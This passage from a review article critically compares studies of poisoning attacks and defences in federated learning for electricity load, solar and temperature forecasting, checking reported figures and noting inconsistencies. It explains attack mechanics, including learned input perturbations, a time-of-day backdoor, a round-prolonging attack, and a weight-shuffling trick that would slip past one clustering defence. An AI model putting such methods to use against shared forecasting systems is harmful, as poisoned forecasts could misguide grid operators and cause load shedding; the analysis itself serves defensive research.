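Later work offers only indirect evidence. *Fed-SAD* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits Qureshi with a defence in which the server sorts the clients' uploaded weights into two groups, excludes the smaller one and averages the rest. The paper discusses this as a way to detect malicious models, but a client that trains honestly on corrupted data also uploads unusual weights. The defence could therefore have been a response to either kind of attack, and it would be unsafe to treat Qureshi's study as evidence about model poisoning alone. The later experiments are clearer because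 their attackers change the weights after training.

### More local training and fewer rounds

In *Rethinking Federated Learning*, Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024) asked whether the training schedule could protect a load forecast. They used hourly demand from the COMED area of PJM, a US grid operator, where load ranged from 7,263 to 21,349 MW. They divided the series among ten clients. Each client trained a three-layer network on five inputs: the load an hour, a day and a week earlier, and the daily and weekly averages.

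One client flipped the weights of part of its model in every round. The paper describes the attack in one place as affecting only the first layer and in another as affecting two layers at a time. With two local epochs per round and 100 rounds, the average client's MAPE rose from 1.4% to 92.2%. The network's last step turns any negative output into zero, and a model that always forecast zero would have a MAPE of 100%, so an error of 92.2% would be consistent with forecasts that had mostly collapsed to zero.

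Manzoor and colleagues then varied the schedule while keeping each client's total training at about 1,000 epochs.

| Local epochs per round | Rounds | Average client MAPE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.06% |
| 3 | 333 | 45.4% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 7 | 143 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

They attribute the improvement to fewer rounds, which give the attacker fewer chances to attack, and to longer local training, which lets each client's model recover from the damage before the next round.

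The reported figures count against the first reason. With two local epochs, the error was 92.2% after 100 rounds and 68.06% after 500. The shorter run ended with the higher error even though it gave the attacker only a fifth as many chances to inject updates. It was also long enough for training to converge without an attack, which took about 53 rounds.

The second reason holds up better, but what it means for an operator depends on which model the error describes. In the one-parameter example, suppose each local epoch halves a client's distance from the correct value of 1, and one client in ten flips its weight. The server's average is then 0.8 times the honest clients' parameter, and training settles at these values:

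| Local epochs | Global model | Honest client's model after local training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.9998 |

Ten epochs of local training almost remove the error from the client's own copy, but the global model still forecasts 20% too low. Manzoor and colleagues report the "average client MAPE" but don't make clear whether they measured it before or after local training. If they measured it afterwards, the 4.3% is evidence that clients can repair a bad model, and a new client that downloaded the global model would get much worse forecasts.

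The experiment also has no attack-free results for most of the schedules and no results for clients that train alone. If ten epochs of local training produce most of the forecast accuracy, a client might lose little by leaving the federation. All ten clients also used load data from the same region, so their models had little opportunity to diverge during long local training. Models trained on households with different habits could diverge more.

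The schedule does reduce communication. Each client downloads and uploads the 38 KB model once per round, so cutting 1,000 rounds to 100 reduces the traffic per client from 76,000 KB to 7,600 KB. Manzoor, Chen and colleagues later used split learning against the same flipping attack in *Reliable Short-Term Load Forecasting using Robust Federated Split Learning Framework* (2025). The client and the server each hold part of the network in split learning, so a client no longer trains and uploads the whole model.

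### Grouping clients by one number

Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable and Lightweight Defense Framework for Resource Constraint Federated Learning*, leave the schedule alone and try to exclude the attackers. Their method, CBAA-FedAvg, is meant for devices with little computing power. The name stands for "Centroid Based Anomaly Aware Federated Averaging". In each round, the server does the following:

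1. It rounds every weight to an 8-bit number between −1 and just under 1.
2. It averages the weights in each layer, then averages the layers, which leaves one number per client.
3. It sorts these numbers into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each item in the group with the nearest average.
4. If the two groups lie further apart than any member lies from its own group's centre, it averages only the models in the larger group. Otherwise it averages everyone's.

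Training stops when the global model's error has not reached a new low in 25 rounds.

Shabbir and colleagues tested the method on PJME, another PJM load series, again with ten clients and a three-layer network. Model poisoners flipped the weights of the first two layers. In a separate test, data poisoners turned each day's load curve upside down, so a morning rise became an equal fall. The table shows the global model's MAPE, which was 2.71% without an attack.

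| Malicious clients | FedAvg, flipped weights | FedAvg, inverted data | CBAA-FedAvg, flipped weights | CBAA-FedAvg, inverted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 4.3% | 12.3% | 2.70% | 2.72% |
| 2 of 10 | 29.2% | 13.3% | 2.71% | 2.73% |
| 3 of 10 | 37.3% | 14.1% | 2.66% | 2.72% |
| 4 of 10 | 48.9% | 16.8% | 2.72% | 2.72% |
| 5 of 10 | 69.5% | 18.9% | 2.71% | 2.75% |

These experiments run both attacks in the same federated system, unlike the mobile traffic experiments. With one malicious client, false data did about six times as much additional damage as flipped weights. With two or more, flipped weights did more. A model poisoner can also train on false data, so the single-client result only means that flipping weights was a poor choice for a lone attacker.

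The damage from false data may also be overstated. The attacker can alter a client's test data as well as its training data, and the server's test set takes 10% of its records from each client. If the inverted records reached that test set, part of the measured error came from comparing reasonable forecasts with false readings.

The figures for CBAA-FedAvg are steady enough to raise some doubt. When five of the ten clients are attackers, the two groups are the same size, so the rule gives the server no basis for choosing the honest one. Yet the preprint reports an error of 2.71% under flipped weights without explaining how the server chose correctly.

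A more serious weakness is that networks that behave differently can have the same average weight. Suppose a layer has the weights 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1. An attacker who sends them in the order −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 changes what the layer does but leaves the average and every later step of the check unchanged. An attacker could shuffle thousands of weights in this way. Shabbir and colleagues tested only attackers who did not try to preserve the average.

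CBAA-FedAvg and two other methods that group clients by their weights all had a MAPE of about 2.70%, so the advantage of CBAA-FedAvg was its speed. It took about six minutes, compared with 11 for spectral clustering and 16 for ZeKoC.

One flipped client in ten raised the error to 4.3% in the study by Shabbir and colleagues and to 92.2% in the study by Manzoor and colleagues, although the two studies share several authors, the type of network and the source of the data. Shabbir and colleagues used five local epochs, a different loss function and early stopping. The number of epochs does not explain the whole gap, because Manzoor and colleagues still measured an error of 22.5% with five epochs. Neither figure can serve as a general estimate of how much one dishonest participant raises the error of a load forecast.

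### Twelve office buildings

Li and colleagues, who described Qureshi's defence, also tested one of their own. They used electricity data from 12 office buildings with similar consumption patterns. Two of the buildings (17%) acted as attackers, and the paper cites research suggesting that attackers do not usually exceed a fifth of participants. Each building trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, on the first 30 days of July and forecast the 31st. The attackers either flipped the signs of their model weights or added random noise to them.

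The Fed-SAD method first looks for a group of at least half the clients whose models point in similar directions, and averages their models. It then gives each client's model less weight the further it is from this average, and the server drops any model whose weight falls below a threshold.

The preprint gives an error for each building. The table shows the means for the ten honest ones.

| Method | No attack | Flipped signs | Added noise |
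|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 8.3% | – | – |
| FedAvg | 7.8% | 21.8% | 17.3% |
| Median | – | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| FoolsGold | – | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Fed-SAD | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

A building that trained alone had an error of 8.3%, which no attacker could affect. Under attack, every federated method except Fed-SAD had a higher error than that. For a building's owner, this comparison matters more than the rise in plain averaging's error from 7.8% to 21.8%, because it shows when joining the federation does more harm than good. Without an attack, plain averaging beat training alone by only half a percentage point, so even a small risk of poisoning could outweigh the benefit.

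Fed-SAD also had lower error than plain averaging when there was no attack, so part of its lead under attack does not come from resisting the attackers. Compared with the attack-free results, the sign-flipping attack raised Fed-SAD's error by about 15% and nearly tripled that of plain averaging. The median and FoolsGold have no attack-free results, so it is impossible to tell how much of their error the attackers caused. All the figures come from forecasts for a single day.

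The published weighting formula raises a further doubt. The server uses a bell curve to convert each model's distance from the average into a score, then uses the softmax function to make each model's weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. As the distances grow, the curve gets wider and flatter, so all the scores approach zero and the weights become almost equal.

Suppose ten honest models lie very close to the average and two false ones lie at a distance of 1 from it. Each false model then gets about 40% of an honest client's weight. At a distance of 10 it gets 91%, and at 100 it gets 99%. As written, the formula would therefore give the most extreme models almost the same weight as honest ones. But Li and colleagues report that when they multiplied the flipped weights by ten, the server identified and removed both attackers. Their program probably calculated the clients' weights differently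 from the formula in the preprint.

A journal version, *Fed-SAD* (2023), appeared in IET Generation, Transmission & Distribution. The formula and error figures discussed here come from the July 2023 preprint.

None of these experiments included a simple limit on update size. Flipped weights differ greatly from the current global model once training is well under way, so such a limit might have prevented much of the damage with little downside.

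### Making training take longer

An attacker can also waste the other participants' time without making the forecasts less accurate. *Securing Intelligent Networks* (Manzoor, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, introduces the Federated Communication Round Attack (Fed-CRA), which increases the number of rounds that training needs. Because the final model is no less accurate, MSE, MAE and MAPE would not reveal the attack.

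The ten-client example shows how such an attack is possible, although Fed-CRA may construct its updates differently. Suppose the server stops once $w$ is within 0.001 of its final value. Starting from 0.8, honest training halves the remaining gap each round and takes eight rounds. If one client instead trains as prescribed but sends −4 times its update, it cancels four of the nine honest updates. The gap then shrinks by only a quarter each round, and training takes 19 rounds. The parameter still ends up at 1 because the attacker's update shrinks along with everyone else's.

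A cap on the number of rounds would limit the waste but make the forecasts less accurate. If the server always stopped after eight rounds, the attacked model would forecast 2% too low, compared with less than 0.1% after honest training. A rule like that of Shabbir and colleagues, which continues training while the error keeps reaching new lows, would let an attacker prolong training with a series of tiny improvements.

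The burden of the extra rounds depends on the system. With the 38 KB network of Manzoor and colleagues, 11 more rounds would add less than 1 MB of traffic per client, which would hardly matter for an office building. The added traffic would matter more for a battery-powered meter on a slow radio link or a system with a much larger model. The journal paper on the attack, *Novel Stealth Communication Round Attack and Robust Incentivized Federated Averaging*, also identifies delay as a problem, since a late forecast may be useless for the decision it was meant to support.

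The thesis proposes Fed-InA, a defence that uses game theory to reward honest clients and penalise malicious ones. It also tests the defence on clients with differing data. In those tests, Fed-InA stabilises the global model by reducing the influence of a client whose consumption pattern differs greatly from the others', even though that client may be honest.

Another defence in the thesis, Federated Random Layer Aggregation, combines only one randomly chosen layer per round, so an attacker can corrupt only that layer in that round, and clients send less data.

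### What a wrong forecast costs the grid

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, and many power stations need hours to start. Operators therefore use the load forecast to decide in advance which stations to run, and they keep some capacity in reserve for forecast errors.

Suppose demand will be 20,000 MW and the forecast is 5% too low. The operator is 1,000 MW short and has to call on reserves that start quickly but cost more. If they cost an extra $60 per megawatt-hour, the error costs $60,000 an hour. If only 700 MW of reserves are available and no neighbouring grid can supply the rest, the operator has to disconnect customers who use the remaining 300 MW (load shedding). A forecast that is 5% too high has the same MAPE of 5%, but it wastes fuel and start-up costs on unneeded power stations, and no customers lose power.

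The average error per client doesn't show whether errors cancel when the forecasts are added together. Suppose 100 buildings use 50 kW each, and each building's forecast typically misses by 5 kW, or 10%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the forecast for the whole group typically misses by 50 kW, or 1%. If a poisoned global model makes every forecast 5 kW too low, the group forecast is 500 kW too low, or 10%. An attack on a shared model can therefore hurt the grid far more than ordinary errors of the same average size.

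The smaller errors in these experiments are probably more dangerous than the largest ones because they are harder to notice. At a true demand of 20,000 MW, a forecast that is 92% too low would be 1,600 MW, less than a quarter of the lowest load in the COMED data, so any basic check would reject it. With one flipped client, Shabbir and colleagues measured a MAPE about 1.6 percentage points above normal. At the same demand, that would make the average error about 310 MW larger than usual, which an operator could easily attribute to the weather.

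*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) examines how manipulated forecasts affect dispatch costs and load shedding. The attacker falsifies the temperature data fed into an already trained forecasting model. The study shows that wrong forecasts can raise dispatch costs and cause load shedding. Because it did not involve federated training, it does not show how often a poisoned update would produce forecast errors of the size and direction needed to cause this harm.

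The federated studies do not fill that gap. Shabbir and colleagues warn of "severe power crises", but like Manzoor and colleagues and Li and colleagues, they measure forecast error and do not run the poisoned forecasts through a model of grid operation. Manzoor and colleagues quote large savings from better load forecasting, including $2.5 million at the utility Xcel Energy, but the works they cite for these savings deal with solar and wind power, so the amounts cannot be used to estimate the cost of a poisoned load forecast.

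## Poisoned training data in energy and temperature forecasts

An attacker who can reach only a meter or a thermometer has to attack the model by corrupting its training data. Two experiments measured how much this harms federated forecasting, one with household electricity and solar panels and the other with temperature maps.

### Twenty buildings in pairs

Sievers and colleagues used the Ausgrid dataset, which contains half-hourly readings from 300 Australian households between July 2010 and June 2013. They paired 20 buildings at random for three rounds of training and made one building in every pair malicious, so the attacker held half the weight in the pair's shared model.

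The attacker changes only the past energy readings in its training inputs, not the weather, calendar features or targets. Each reading can change by at most $\gamma$, which is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on the normalised scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, as is common, a change of 0.9 is most of the gap between a building's lowest and highest readings.

In the simpler version, the attacker draws each change at random between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. In the other, it learns the changes:

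1. It trains a stand-in forecasting model, $f_{\text{sur}}$, on its own clean data and freezes it.
2. It trains a second network, the generator $G$, which turns a series of readings $x$ into a series of changes, $\epsilon=\gamma\tanh(G(x))$.
3. It adds these changes to its data and trains the shared model on the result.

The generator minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\lVert y-f_{\text{sur}}(x+\epsilon)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

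The first term rewards large forecasting errors and the second penalises large changes. Sievers and colleagues call the generator a generative adversarial network (GAN), although it lacks the competing second network that a GAN normally has. The attacker needs no leaked model because the stand-in uses only the attacker's own data.

The two versions have the same limit on changes, but their changes probably differ in size. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$, changing a reading by 0.9 adds a penalty of only 0.00008 to the generator's loss, which does little to keep changes below the limit. Random changes of up to 0.9 have a root mean square of 0.52, so the learned changes could be up to 1.7 times as large, and some of their extra effect may come from size.

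A model that forecasts the next reading as $w$ times the past one shows how false inputs spoil a forecast. Suppose both readings are 1, so the correct $w$ is 1. Two buildings each train to their own optimum and average their values of $w$, but one is an attacker that alters its inputs. If it adds random changes of up to 0.9 in either direction, with a mean square of 0.27, its best $w$ falls to $1/(1+0.27)=0.79$ and the average is 0.89. If it adds 0.9 every time, its best $w$ is $1/1.9=0.53$ and the average is 0.76. The honest building's forecasts are then 11% too low in the first case and 24% too low in the second. With one attacker among ten clients, adding 0.9 every time would make the honest clients' forecasts only 5% too low.

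The table shows how much the RMSE of the unmodified buildings rose. Net demand is load minus solar output.

| Forecast | Random, 0.3 | Random, 0.6 | Random, 0.9 | Learned, 0.3 | Learned, 0.6 | Learned, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 4% | 14% | 20% | 20% | 26% | 46% |
| Solar output | 10% | 26% | 41% | 41% | 93% | 131% |
| Net demand | 7% | 22% | 27% | 25% | 49% | 27% |

A 131% increase in RMSE makes the MSE more than five times as high. Sievers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that solar forecasts worsened most because solar output is similar from building to building, so a false pattern from one building carries over to others.

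For net demand, the two kinds of change did equal damage at the highest intensity, but only because the learned changes did less damage there than at an intensity of 0.6. The paper reports no repeated runs, so this could be a chance result and is weak evidence that learned changes lose their advantage on net demand.

The attackers received the same model as their partners, so their own forecasts also got worse. Their RMSE rose by 128% for solar output and 48% for load. An attacker who still wanted good forecasts would have to keep a separate, unpoisoned model.

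### A backdoor that opens by the clock

According to *TimeGuard* (2026), BackTime (2024) was the first backdoor attack on forecasting models. It plants trigger patterns in the training data, each followed by the values the attacker wants the model to forecast. In *BadTime* (2025), the attacker controls the platform on which the victim trains its model. During forecasting, the attacker triggers the backdoor by writing a short pattern into a few of the model's inputs, for example by tampering with some smart meters.

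Sievers and colleagues use the time of day as the trigger, so their attacker needs access only during training. The attacker changes the training examples from the four half-hour steps between 10:30 and 12:30. The network receives the time as the sine and cosine of the position in the day (0 and −1 at noon), so it can learn to behave differently in those two hours. Because the backdoor is active every day, anyone who sorts forecast errors by hour could find it. The attack also only raises the error during those hours, whereas BackTime and BadTime steer the model towards a chosen forecast.

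The next table gives the increase in the unmodified buildings' RMSE at the highest intensity, inside and outside the window.

| Forecast | Random, inside | Random, outside | Learned, inside | Learned, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| Solar output | 18% | 17% | 48% | 25% |
| Net demand | 24% | 4% | 26% | 4% |

The largest increase, 48%, came from an attack that would be fairly easy to notice because it also raised the solar error by a quarter during the rest of the day. Random changes raised the solar error by almost the same amount at all hours, which is ordinary poisoning. The attack on net demand came closest to a true backdoor.

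Some of the building-level figures for the backdoor are wrong. For load under learned changes, Sievers and colleagues report a mean error of 0.0840 but a range that starts at 0.1239, and a mean cannot lie below the lowest value. The same ranges appear in their results for all-day poisoning, so they probably copied them from there.

### Which network the buildings train

Sievers and colleagues ran every attack on two networks. One is a plain network with two layers of 32 units. The other is a mixture of experts, in which four small networks each compute an output and a fifth sets the weight of each output. The table shows the rise in RMSE under learned changes at the highest intensity.

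| Forecast and attack | Plain network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Load, all hours | 62% | 38% |
| Solar output, all hours | 152% | 109% |
| Load, backdoor window | 11% | 7% |
| Solar output, backdoor window | 59% | 37% |
| Net demand, backdoor window | 38% | 15% |

The often-quoted 131% and 48% for solar output appear to be averages of the two networks, so operators of the plain network should expect worse results. Under random changes at all hours, the two networks had nearly the same error. Sievers and colleagues think the mixture-of-experts network can route around local damage, but they did not examine which experts it used under attack.

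### Four defences for the buildings

Sievers and colleagues tried clusters of five instead of two, weights based on each client's validation loss, up to 50 epochs of retraining on each honest building's own data, and all three together. The first table covers poisoning at all hours, and the second covers the backdoor window. Each cell gives the change in RMSE from a clean federation without defences, first for random and then for learned changes. A minus sign means the forecasts were better than they were without an attack.

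| Defence, all hours | Load | Solar output | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% / 46% | 41% / 131% | 27% / 27% |
| Clusters of five | 3% / 1% | 19% / 35% | 6% / 9% |
| Weights by validation loss | 17% / 4% | 17% / 2% | 23% / 4% |
| Retraining | −11% / −11% | −1% / −2% | −13% / −13% |
| All three | −17% / −17% | 2% / 1% | −18% / −18% |

| Defence, backdoor window | Load | Solar output | Net demand |
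|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% / 10% | 16% / 45% | 22% / 27% |
| Clusters of five | −1% / −4% | 11% / 14% | 5% / 8% |
| Weights by validation loss | 12% / 13% | 12% / 10% | 28% / 21% |
| Retraining | −4% / −4% | 0% / 0% | −2% / −4% |
| All three | −12% / −12% | 1% / 1% | −10% / −11% |

(The solar backdoor appears here with 45% instead of 48%. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Retraining looks like the best single measure, but the experiment cannot show how much of its benefit is protection against poisoning. After retraining, load forecasts had an RMSE of 0.1023 where the attack had made random changes and 0.1027 where it had made learned ones, although the attacked models had differed widely before retraining. The retrained model therefore hardly depends on what the building received from the server. A building that had never joined the federation might do just as well, but Sievers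 and colleagues report no results for buildings that train alone. They also did not test retraining in a federation without an attack, so the 11% improvement may be what retraining achieves even without poisoning. The same uncertainty applies to Manzoor and colleagues' load forecasts, in which longer local training hid the damage.

The result for larger clusters also overstates their benefit. Sievers and colleagues assume one attacker per cluster, so when they replaced ten clusters of two with four clusters of five, the number of attackers fell from ten to four. If all ten had stayed, they would still have made up half of the average cluster. Larger clusters help when a federation has few attackers, but not when attackers make up a high share of its clients.

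Weighting by validation loss worked well against learned changes at all hours and poorly against everything else. A backdoor limited to two hours affects only a twelfth of the day. If errors are initially equal throughout the day and the backdoor doubles the attacker's MSE in those two hours without affecting the others, the attacker's total loss rises by 8%. With weights inversely proportional to loss, the attacker's share in a pair then falls from 50% to 48%. For load under learned changes, weighting made the forecasts slightly worse.

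It also matters who measures the loss. Sievers and colleagues describe a trusted validation set in their method but "local validation loss" in their set-up. If each client reports its own loss, an attacker can falsely report a low one.

### A cold bias and a hot patch

In the temperature experiment, Chichifoi and colleagues used data from 2015 to 2020 from a European reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with model output. Its grid points are 5.5 km apart, so each of the nine clients' tiles is about 350 km across. The forecasting model is a U-Net, a network that condenses a map into coarse features and rebuilds it at full resolution. Direct links carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second.

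Malicious clients falsified the target maps in one of two ways and left the input maps unchanged. The bias attack lowered every target temperature by 2 K. The patch attack set a 20-by-20 square of grid points in the top-left corner of each target map to 45 °C, the highest temperature on the model's scale. The square was about 110 km wide and covered a tenth of the tile.

The table gives the results measured against the true temperatures. Bias is forecast minus truth, so a negative value means the forecasts were too cold on average.

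| Attack | Malicious clients | MSE, attack from the start | Bias | MSE, attack from round 5 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | 4.124 | −0.04 K | – | – |
| Bias | 1 | 7.742 | −1.88 K | 4.462 | −1.75 K |
| Bias | 3 | 8.595 | −2.08 K | 7.603 | −1.87 K |
| Bias | 5 | 8.250 | −2.09 K | 6.999 | −1.71 K |
| Patch | 1 | 4.274 | +0.39 K | 4.462 | +0.21 K |
| Patch | 3 | 4.742 | +0.18 K | 4.756 | −0.03 K |
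| Patch | 5 | 22.168 | +1.11 K | 20.100 | +1.06 K |

Chichifoi and colleagues report that a single client can shift forecasts by up to −1.7 K. The nearest figure in their table is −1.75 K, for one client that starts attacking in round 5. That row cannot be right, because its mean absolute error is 1.597 K, and a mean absolute error cannot be smaller than the size of the mean bias. Its error figures are also identical to those of the late patch attack by one client. The row for a client that attacks from the start has no such problem and shows a larger shift, −1.88 K.

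Even that shift is surprisingly large. If one client in nine lowers its targets by 2 K, averaging should lower the forecasts by roughly 0.2 K, and five such clients should lower them by about 1.1 K. Neural networks do not average exactly, but here one client shifted the forecasts by almost the full 2 K, and five shifted them by slightly more. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that a persistent bias eventually dominates through repeated averaging, but the eight honest clients pull the other way just as persistently. The figures look more like the result of every client training on lowered targets. The code is public, so someone could check this. Until then, it would be unwise to conclude that one weather service in nine can shift everyone's forecasts by nearly 2 K.

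The patch attack did serious damage only when a majority of clients were malicious. With one malicious client from the start, the MSE rose by 4%, and with three it rose by 15%. With five, it was 5.4 times as high as without the attack, well above the "more than triple" in the abstract. The MAE rose by only 70% because the errors in the patch were large but most of the map was little affected. If all the additional error lay inside the patch, forecasts there would be off by about 14 K.

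That is far more than the regional anomaly of over +3.5 K that the paper highlights. That figure comes from a column labelled "minimum bias", whose entries are often higher than those for "maximum bias". The columns may compare the coldest and warmest temperatures in the forecast maps with those in the true maps. If so, the figure means the coldest forecast temperature was 3.6 K warmer than the coldest true temperature, and we can learn little from it about the patch.

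Chichifoi and colleagues warn that local falsifications spread to neighbouring regions through spatial dependencies in the weather. A simpler explanation could be that all clients use the same network, which receives no information about where a tile lies on the map. If the network learns to predict heat in the top-left corner, it will tend to do so in every tile, however far from the attacker's.

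### Why the direction of an error matters

Squared error treats a forecast that is 2 K too cold like one that is 2 K too warm. The mean bias keeps the sign, and the two measures are related:

$$\text{MSE}=(\text{mean bias})^2+\text{variance of the errors}$$

Without an attack, the squared bias is close to zero and the variance accounts for nearly all of the 4.124. With one biased client from the start, the squared bias is $1.88^2\approx3.5$ and the variance is 4.2. The attack shifted all the forecasts down but barely changed their scatter.

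The choice of measure can therefore reverse the ranking of attacks. Five patch attackers caused an MSE of 22.2, compared with 8.3 for five biased clients, but only about half the mean bias. The patch attack would do more harm to a fruit grower inside the patch, while the biased clients would do more harm to a utility that estimates heating demand for the whole region.

The consequences also depend on the sign of the forecast error. If a city issues heat alerts at 35 °C, a forecast 2 K too cold suppresses the alert on a day that reaches 36 °C, while one 2 K too warm can cause a false alarm. In electricity, according to *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), attackers who want to cause blackouts lower the load records, while raising the records makes forecasts too high. Sievers and colleagues report only the RMSE, so the 46% increase in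 load error doesn't show whether the grid would have had too much power or too little.

A constant bias is also the easiest error to correct. The temperature model forecasts three hours ahead, so a weather service that compares each forecast with the next measurement would soon find that the forecasts are 1.9 K too low and could add the difference. Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that such an attack could hide a warming trend, but that would work only if people judged the trend by forecasts instead of measured temperatures.

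### What the trimmed-mean percentages compare

Chichifoi and colleagues also replaced averaging with a trimmed mean at a trimming ratio of 0.2. They report that this limited damage from bias attacks to 2–13%, while patch attacks showed "281–603% amplification". These percentages have different baselines, so the table lists each aggregation rule next to its own clean result.

| Attack from the start | Averaging, MSE | Change from clean averaging | Trimmed mean, MSE | Change from clean trimmed mean |
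|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.124 | – | 4.391 | – |
| Bias, 1 client | 7.742 | +88% | 4.682 | +7% |
| Bias, 3 clients | 8.595 | +108% | 4.295 | −2% |
| Bias, 5 clients | 8.250 | +100% | 4.354 | −1% |
| Patch, 1 client | 4.274 | +4% | 15.813 | +260% |
| Patch, 3 clients | 4.742 | +15% | 33.350 | +660% |
| Patch, 5 clients | 22.168 | +438% | 22.421 | +411% |

The 13% is the difference between the trimmed mean under attack and clean averaging, so it includes the 6% that trimming adds without an attack. No increase in the table equals 2%, and the closest match is a 2% decrease from the clean trimmed mean. The 603% is the difference between the trimmed mean and averaging when both face the same patch attack by three clients. The 281% fits no baseline exactly. It would be 270% against averaging under the same attack and 283% against clean averaging.

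Chichifoi and colleagues argue that the results differ because a uniform bias produces outlying parameters, which the rule trims away. A patch produces parameters within the natural variation between regions, so the rule keeps them and discards legitimate ones.

The numbers do not fit this explanation well. With nine clients, a ratio of 0.2 removes one or two values from each end, leaving seven or five. If five clients are biased, at least four of the seven values, or three of the five, still come from them. This should make the forecasts more than 1 K too cold and add about 1.3 to the MSE, but the MSE was slightly lower than without an attack.

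For the patch, even if the trimming rule always kept a single attacker's values and discarded only honest ones, the attacker's weight would rise from a ninth to at most a fifth. Under plain averaging, three attackers with a third of the weight raised the MSE by only 15%, so a fifth of the weight should not raise it by 260%. Five attackers also did less damage than three, which is odd. Each result seems to come from a single training run, and a run that failed for some other reason would look the same. The experiment suggests that trimming can backfire when clients' data differ, but the size of the effect needs confirmation.

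### False data and false updates across the studies

The table lists the main results alongside those for injected updates in traffic and load forecasts. Each increase is relative to the same method without an attack, except for the clusters of five, which are compared with clean clusters of two.

| Study | Route | Attacker share | Limit on the attacker | Defence | Metric | Error increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
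| Zheng and Li, texts in Milan | Updates | 20% | Very high cap on length | None | MSE | About 4 billion-fold |
| Zheng and Li, texts in Milan | Updates | 20% | 40 times the median length | Size check | MSE | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Updates | 20% | Scaling factor near 20 | None | MSE | Over 1,000-fold |
| Manzoor and colleagues | Updates | 10% | Flips weights only | None | MAPE | From 1.4% to 92.2% |
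| Shabbir and colleagues | Updates | 10% | Flips weights only | None | MAPE | From 2.7% to 4.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Updates | 17% | Flips weights only | None | Percentage error | From 7.8% to 21.8% |
| Shabbir and colleagues | Data | 10% | Inverts daily load curves | None | MAPE | From 2.7% to 12.3% |
| Zheng and Li, pooled training | Data | 20% | 20% of the traffic range | None | MSE | 83% |
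| Sievers and colleagues, solar | Data | 50% | 0.9 on the normalised scale | None | RMSE | 131% |
| Sievers and colleagues, solar | Data | 20% | 0.9 on the normalised scale | Clusters of five | RMSE | 35% |
| Chichifoi and colleagues, bias | Data | 11% | Targets 2 K lower | None | MSE | 88% |
| Chichifoi and colleagues, bias | Data | 11% | Targets 2 K lower | Trimmed mean | MSE | 7% |
| Chichifoi and colleagues, patch | Data | 56% | A tenth of each target map | None | MSE | 438% |

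(The study by Qureshi and colleagues is missing because its route is uncertain. Sievers and colleagues describe it as data poisoning by sign flipping and added noise, but they give no figures.)

The largest increases in forecast error come from altering model updates directly, since honest training on bounded data would hardly produce updates of that size. These increases disappear once the server limits the length of updates. The remaining increases are moderate, and neither altering updates nor poisoning training data is clearly worse. Most of the variation among them has other causes.

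The results differ partly because the attackers had different weight. The solar error rose by 131% when attackers held half of each cluster and by 35% when they held a fifth. The studies also use different metrics. Expressed as RMSE, the patch attack's 438% becomes 132%, practically the same as the solar result, the 88% from a single biased client becomes 37%, and Zheng and Li's 83% from false records becomes 35%. The studies also differ in data, network, number of rounds and attack method, and a client that only flips its weights uses very little of the freedom that a model poisoner has.

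*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) argues that one client can wreck training by sending false updates, but that it may take many clients to do significant damage with false data. The distinction matters less in federations as small as these, where false data from one building in a pair was enough to do significant damage.

Two of the forecasting studies tested both data poisoning and model poisoning in the same federation. In Shabbir and colleagues' load forecasts, false data did more harm than flipped weights only when there was a single attacker. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that used random updates and attacks that flipped targets on the same highway traffic data. The table shows the MSE under some of the defences they compared.

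| Defence | Random updates | Flipped targets | Flipped targets, constrained and scaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGSAFE | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |
| RFA | 0.0052 | 0.0126 | 0.0135 |
| Krum | 0.0107 | 0.0257 | 0.0049 |
| FLAME | 0.0133 | 0.0297 | 0.0358 |
| FoolsGold | 0.4878 | 0.1333 | 2.394 |
| Multi-Krum | 6.326 | 0.0279 | 1.001 |

The more harmful attack depended on the defence. Multi-Krum withstood flipped targets, but random updates ruined the forecasts. Krum and RFA had higher errors with flipped targets than with random updates.

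The last column comes closest to isolating the effect of manipulating the update, because the attackers trained on the same kind of false data and also manipulated the update. This raised the error under six of the nine defences and lowered it under three. The increase was large under weak defences, such as FoolsGold and Multi-Krum, and small or negative under the others. Two other ways of manipulating the update changed the error little. One left the MSE identical to four decimal places under seven of the nine defences, so it may not have taken effect. The tables contain no results without a defence, so they do not show how much manipulating the update adds to the error under plain averaging.
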